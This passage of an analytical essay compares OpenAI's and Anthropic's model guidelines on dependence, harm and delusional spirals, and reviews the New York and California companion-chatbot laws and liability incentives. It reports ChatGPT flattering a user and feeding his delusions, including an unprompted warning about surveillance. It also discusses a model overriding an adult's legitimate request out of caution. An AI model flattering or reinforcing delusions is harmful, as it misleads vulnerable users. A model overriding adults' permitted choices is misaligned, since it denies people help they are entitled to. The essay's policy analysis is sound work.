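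A fixed rule is easier for outsiders to check, while judgement adapts better to unforeseen cases. Neither guarantees good behaviour, and both companies admit that their models do not always follow these documents. The Decoder quotes an early 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, which included the aim that models should act as "a firm sounding board" for users' ideas, but OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update that April.

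OpenAI's fixed rule on dependence bars its model from engaging in a relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. Anthropic's standard allows for differences between users, but it is hard to apply to someone who reflects mostly in conversation with the chatbot.

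Anthropic generally considers direct harm worse than harm that someone else freely commits with the model's help, and compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a class to a future burglar. It also holds the model to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what someone asked it to do. OpenAI lists harm from following instructions as one of three kinds of risk, along with pursuing the wrong goal and making mistakes. It forbids the model to help a user who reveals an illegal purpose, even with information the model would otherwise give.

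By Anthropic's standard, ChatGPT's unprompted warning to Brooks that a security agency was probably watching him is worse than helping him write a letter he had asked for. This seems right, but a user in a spiral may ask for the letter only because of an earlier unprompted reply. A model that checks only whether it is following an instruction will miss its own part in producing that instruction.

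The constitution also leaves much to more specific guidelines. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* criticizes the constitution's account of these guidelines as brief and abstract, with only broad examples, such as where to draw lines on psychological advice.

### Companion-chatbot laws

Legislators have begun to require some of these measures. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026.

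| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer service | Systems that simulate a sustained relationship, for instance by remembering earlier sessions and asking unprompted emotional questions |
| Suicide and self-harm | The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services | The operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services |
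| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Required if a reasonable person could be misled | Required at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California gives operators extra duties when they know a user is a minor. The chatbot must tell the minor it is an AI system, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and have safeguards against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report that includes the number of crisis referrals they made.

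Both laws deal with suicide and with confusion about whether the chatbot is human, but neither deals directly with delusions. In 300 hours of conversation, New York's rule could have produced about 100 reminders that Brooks was not talking to a human. He already knew that, and his mistake was believing the chatbot's claims about mathematics and encryption. It's also uncertain whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion under either law's definition, especially New York's.

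California's reports could also mislead. A company may make few referrals because its users are healthy or because its detector is poor, and one that makes many may be better at noticing distress. The count would be more useful if companies also had to report how often their detectors miss real cases.

### Privacy, freedom and abandonment

A company can detect a spiral only by examining conversations that people regard as private, and many of its alarms are likely to be false. Weak evidence may be enough for software to make its next reply more careful. A human reviewer should need stronger evidence before reading a conversation, because some people will stop mentioning suicide if they expect a stranger to read what they write. The company should contact the police only if there is a specific and serious threat.

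Testing a model intrudes less on users than monitoring them individually. For its recovery tests, Anthropic used conversations that people had shared anonymously through a feedback button. This protects privacy, but it may miss conversations with people in the middle of a delusion, who may see nothing to complain about.

Protecting users can also mean overriding their wishes. In one *Model Spec* example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The recommended reply suggests resting and talking to someone instead of offering flights. Yet adults are entitled to take sudden holidays. Anthropic's constitution tells the model to express concern about a risky but legal venture and then respect the person's decision, although it also asks for more care with vulnerable people.

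A method from the constitution can help the model protect users who are ill without insulting those who are healthy. The model should imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the reply that would be best for all of them. If 1,000 people write that they have noticed a pattern in pi, nearly all are healthy, and a warning about mania would insult them. An honest assessment of the pattern would serve everyone, including the few who are becoming ill. If 1,000 people send a transcript that includes a week without sleep and letters to intelligence agencies, many more of them will be ill, which justifies a more intrusive reply. The model should therefore start with accurate replies, which burden healthy users very little, and become more intrusive as signs of illness accumulate.

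A distressed user may experience too much caution as abandonment. The *Model Spec* tells the model never to change the subject or quit when someone discusses their mental health, and counts only referring them to a therapist and a hotline as a failure. But staying in the conversation can deepen the user's dependence. The model can reduce this risk by refusing to add to a delusion or help with a suicide plan while continuing the conversation, and by helping the user contact someone specific. If a company has to withdraw a companion persona, it could warn attached users in advance.

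### Should knowing more make a company more liable?

OpenAI's safety system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack, and the plaintiffs now use that flag against the company. A competitor that didn't monitor its users would have no such record. If companies are liable only for dangers they know about, they have an incentive not to monitor.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a chatbot has a fault that would cause $50 million of harm. Testing for it costs $1 million and fixing it costs $5 million. If a company pays only for faults it knew about, not testing costs it nothing, while testing costs $2 million on average ($1 million for the test plus a 20 per cent chance of a $5 million repair). If it must also pay for faults it should have discovered, not testing costs $10 million on average, so it will test. Strict liability has the same effect, because the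 company pays regardless of what it knew.

What a company should do also depends on whether it knows about a pattern across users or about one person. If it knows that 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning, it has a reason to improve the model and its referrals, but it does not know that a particular person is in danger. If staff have read one person's plan, they may owe more to that person or a potential victim. In both cases, the company should be liable for failing to respond reasonably to what it knew or should have known, not merely for having the knowledge.

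The law can also make it safer for developers to look for faults in their products. Plaintiffs in American federal courts generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. Legislators could extend the idea by requiring every large developer to run the same multi-turn tests and publish the results, so that careful companies would not be the only ones revealing problems. They could also reduce penalties for companies that find a fault, report it and fix it promptly, but not for those that knowingly keep selling the faulty product unchanged.
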